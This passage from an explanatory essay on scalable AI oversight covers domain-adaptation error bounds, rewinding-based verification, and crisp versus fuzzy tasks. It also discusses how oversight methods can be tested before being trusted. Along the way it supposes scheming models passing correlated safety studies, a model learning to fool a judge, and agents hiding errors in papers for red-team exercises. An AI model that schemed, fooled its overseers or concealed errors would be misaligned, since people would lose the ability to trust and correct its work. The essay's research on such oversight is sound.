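The source error is the share of translations that the rule misjudges, and the target error is the share of plans that it misjudges. D measures how much the two kinds of task differ in ways the rules in the set can detect. For each pair of rules, the share of translations on which they give different verdicts is compared with the share of plans on which they do. D is the largest gap between those two shares for any pair. λ (lambda) is the smallest total of source error and target error that any single rule in the set achieves.

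The proof takes three steps. Call the overseer's rule h and the best single rule h\*.

1. If h misjudges a plan, then either h\* misjudges it too or the two rules disagree about it. So h's target error is at most h\*'s target error plus the share of plans on which they disagree.
2. By the definition of D, that share is at most D more than the share of translations on which they disagree.
3. If they disagree about a translation, one of them has misjudged it. So that share is at most h's source error plus h\*'s source error.

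Adding these up gives h's source error, plus D, plus h\*'s two errors, which together are λ.

Suppose the overseer misjudges 10% of translations, D is 8 percentage points, and the best single rule misjudges 3% of translations and 4% of plans. Then λ is 7%, and the overseer misjudges at most 25% of plans. If the best single rule instead misjudges 40% of plans, λ is 43% and the limit rises to 61%, which is higher than the error rate from tossing a coin. No rule in the set has a total error below λ, so in this second case an overseer who misjudges 10% of translations must misjudge at least 33% of plans.

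Researchers can calculate the source error from the withheld verdicts. They can estimate D without knowing which outputs are right, because it depends only on how often rules disagree. But part of λ is the best rule's error on plans, which nobody can measure without labels showing which plans are faulty, and those labels are missing.

Ben-David and colleagues focus on cases where there is good reason to expect a small λ. For example, a spam filter trained on one group's email should be useful to a new user, because people mostly agree about what spam is. It is much less clear that one rule can identify both faulty translations and faulty plans.

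D could also be so large that the bound guarantees nothing. Code and prose look very different, so D may be close to 100% if the set contains many kinds of rule. An oversight method might reduce D by having the overseer look only at something both tasks share, such as whether the model answered a critic's objections. But answered objections might be a good sign in a translation and a poor one in a plan, which would make λ large.

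In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that, without target labels, neither a small D nor a small λ is enough by itself to guarantee success with any learning method. One of their examples, adapted to oversight, has 1,000 translations and 1,000 plans that alternate when sorted by length, the shortest being a plan. All the translations are wrong and all the plans are right. The only available rules accept everything below some length and reject the rest. A rule that makes no mistakes on translations must reject the shortest translation and everything longer, so it rejects at least 999 of the 1,000 plans. Yet D is only 0.1%, because the translations and plans have almost the same lengths.

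These theorems concern what can be guaranteed, and Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note that people, animals and machines clearly do adapt to new tasks in practice. An overseer's skill may carry over from translations to plans, but low error on translations cannot guarantee that it will.

### Guarantees that hold for any judge

A mathematical proof might let a guarantee carry over without labels from the target task. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) studies how a weak verifier can check a long computation by questioning a more powerful AI. Its guarantee holds for any *oracle*, a black box that answers questions during the computation. The oracle could be a program or a person's judgement. In one example, a model reads hundreds of pages of company records and decides which laws the company has broken. A person would judge a few of the questions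 on which the result depends instead of reading everything.

The model has to commit to an answer to every question. Suppose the final result would stay the same even if 1% of the answers changed. A wrong result then requires more than 1% of the model's answers to be false, so a person who checks 300 at random has at least a 95% chance of finding a false one. The verifier also returns the model to a saved state between questions, so it cannot adjust its answers to what it has already been asked. Unlike debate, this method does not assume that one of the models is truthful.

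Few research plans would meet the condition that small changes make no difference, because one bad assumption can ruin a plan. The method also guarantees only that the result follows from the oracle's answers, so if people systematically misjudge the small questions, it will confirm a wrong result.

### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute apply these doubts to AI agents that do alignment research. They use Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks, from *Musings on the Alignment Problem* (2024). A *crisp task* has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Proving a theorem is crisp, and so is translating a program, even one too long for anyone to review. A *fuzzy task* lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

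Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't define a bus exactly. In a *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task*, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a new model's safety, human judgement is systematically flawed.

Developers hope to use each generation of AI to help show that the next one is safe. The research would produce an estimate of the probability that the new model is not scheming. Researchers cannot safely test for scheming by giving the model a chance to do serious harm, so they study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and then have to judge what the results imply.

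Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could go badly wrong even if no AI tries to sabotage the research. Scientists often correct mistakes through later work. For example, physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. But if a safety assessment is too optimistic, developers may release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. The agents therefore have to make these judgements well the first time, but training them on human approval would teach them the mistakes that reviewers miss.

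One alternative is to train agents on an easier task, which Bowkis and colleagues call a *training proxy*, and hope the skill carries over. For instance, the true task might be to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy might be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An agent could become excellent at predicting those results and still design bad experiments, because the tests might not measure honesty. As with λ, to check whether the skill carried over, someone would have to evaluate the experiments the agent designs, which nobody can do reliably.

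They think researchers could solve this either by learning to predict how skills generalise or by developing oversight methods good enough to evaluate the true task. The second option requires knowing that those methods work on uncheckable tasks, and tests on translations alone cannot show that.

### Combining evidence that shares a flaw

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Suppose ten studies find no sign of scheming, and a scheming model would have a 20% chance of passing each one. If the studies are independent, its chance of passing all ten is about one in ten million. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and a scheming model passes all of them whenever that theory is wrong. If the theory has a 20% chance of being wrong, a scheming model has a 20% chance of passing all ten.

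AI research is especially prone to this, because copies of one model share the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. Pfau, another co-author of the paper, argues elsewhere that human science is trustworthy largely because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. Pfau adds that even work that looks precise depends on fuzzy judgements. For example, a model that writes code for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, and reviewers cannot check all of these choices.

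Oversight experiments usually score outputs one at a time, so they don't test how well overseers combine evidence. Translation tasks could test this. An overseer could accept 20 translated functions and then estimate the chance that the whole program is right. If each function has a 2% chance of a fault and the faults are independent, there is a 33% chance of at least one. If the same misunderstanding of C would cause all the faults, so that they occur together or not at all, the chance is only 2%. Checking many whole programs would show whether overseers' estimates account for shared causes.

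Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is more hopeful in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Leike argues that developers need only a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they can trust to do the rest, so they don't have to align a superintelligence directly. People could still understand such a model's work, since alignment research is their own field. Leike also notes that several areas of alignment already have a measure of progress, such as performance gap recovered. Bowkis and colleagues would reply that people may understand every paper such a model writes and still misjudge what the papers imply together.

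### Refuting a method and certifying it

Developers can still learn a lot from checkable tasks. If someone claims that a method makes overseers reliable on any kind of work, failure on translations refutes the claim. Success on translations doesn't show that the method works on other tasks, because the method may depend on something that only translations have.

A failure on a checkable task is evidence against using the method on research plans only if its cause is also present in plans. A judge who fails because the code is too long to trace may do well on a two-page plan. Irving therefore recommends small experiments designed around one obstacle that is likely to matter for superhuman systems. Barnes's debates, for example, used physics problems with known answers, but they exposed a weakness that gives reason to doubt debate on problems without known answers. Similarly, if a model in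 training learns to fool a judge on mathematics, where errors are fairly easy to confirm, developers have little reason to trust that judge on plans.

A comparison between methods may also carry over even when the error rates do not. Suppose critique reduces the false acceptance rate from 40% to 20% on translations, and from 80% to 60% on plans. Someone who tested only translations would badly underestimate both rates on plans but would still choose the better method. In the same reading experiment, human and model judges both ranked debate above consultancy even though their scores were far apart, which gives some support for this.

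The ranking of oversight methods can also change from one task to another. A critic trained to name an input on which two programs differ might be the best method for checking program translations but useless for plans, which have no inputs. Anthropic's agents found a training method that improved results on chat preferences and mathematics but made them worse on code.

Success on many varied tasks is better evidence than success on one. Suppose researchers draw 15 tasks at random from a large collection and a method succeeds on all of them. As with random tests of a program, they can then be 95% confident that the method would fail on less than about 18% of the collection. If they had drawn only one task and the method had succeeded, that limit would be 95% of the collection. The calculation doesn't extend to uncheckable tasks, because the collection can include only tasks that researchers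 have some way to score.

That restriction may already have affected research. Leike reports that Anthropic spent much of 2025 studying oversight of hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks it has labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so its methods had nothing to improve. If so, the fuzzy tasks that researchers can score may be a poor guide to the ones they can't.

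### Whether broad training will generalise

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects skills to carry over as developers train models on more kinds of task. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he compares reinforcement learning with the training of earlier language models. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of literary text and did not generalise well to other kinds of text, but GPT-2 generalised better because it was trained on a broad sample of the internet. Developers began reinforcement learning with mathematics contests, then moved to code and are now adding many other tasks, so he expects generalisation to improve in the same way. He says models already show "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't".

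Amodei is 90% confident that AI will amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Part of his remaining doubt is about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that models have become good at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but doubt that training on verifiable tasks is the reason. People can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers can train models on human feedback or have models criticise their own drafts. If that explains the improvement, the improvement is not evidence that skills will carry over to tasks where human feedback is unreliable.

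Irving and Amodei already disagreed about this at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Irving's doubts come partly from training Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. After the team also trained it to write poetry, it still avoided such statements in factual answers but readily wrote racist poems. Sparrow was far weaker than current models, and Irving accepts that better models may generalise better, but he thinks developers rely on this too much.

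Irving still expects models to become good at fuzzy tasks fairly soon, as companies collect training data for work that is harder and harder to verify. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether people can rely on models' judgement once nobody can check it, rather than about what models will be able to do. The transfer studies don't settle this. Training on verified mathematics improved conversation, but people can judge most conversations. If Amodei is right, a model trained on many kinds of verdict should also become better at overseeing uncheckable work, but confirming that would require someone to evaluate the work.

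### Three ways to rehearse

Bowkis and colleagues recommend testing oversight methods on two other kinds of task. The first is work that experts can judge but novices cannot, as in the sandwiching experiments that Bowman and colleagues described. The second is research that people finished after the model's training cutoff. An experimenter could give an agent the notes, code and meeting records from the middle of a project, let it continue the work, and compare its conclusions with what the researchers eventually found.

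| | Equivalence checking | Work that experts can judge | Finished research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Mostly computer time | Hours of expert time for each output | Collecting project records, then comparing results |
| Certainty of the verdict | High with a proof, lower with tests | Limited by experts' mistakes and disagreements | Limited by whether the published result is right |
| Can it score work that no expert can judge? | Yes | No | Sometimes, if later results settle the question |
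| Likeness to uncheckable research | Low | Moderate | High |

Experts can judge the fuzzy questions that equivalence checking leaves out, such as whether an experiment supports its conclusion. But they cannot judge arguments beyond human understanding, and suitable tasks become scarcer as models overtake the experts.

Finished research comes closest to the real problem, because nobody knew the answer when the work began. But a finished project may stop being a usable test once newer models have been trained on its results. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models whose training data ends earlier, which leaves more projects to choose from. The recorded outcome can also be wrong. An answer key based on the physics of 1880 would have counted belief in the aether as correct. Even a correct outcome is an imperfect measure of a plan, because success depends partly on luck.

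Bowkis and colleagues also propose having one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them. The experimenter would then know where at least some of the errors are without needing an expert to find them. But inserted errors, like artificial bugs in code, may be easier to spot than real ones.

Training a model against an overseer takes many thousands of verdicts, which an equivalence checker could supply but experts could not. Researchers could therefore use translation first to eliminate methods that fail under such training, and then use experts' time and the limited supply of finished projects to test the remaining methods on more realistic tasks. They would still need to try some methods on fuzzy tasks from the start, because a method that helps people weigh conflicting evidence might not help with translation and so be eliminated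 before anyone tested it on the work it was meant for.
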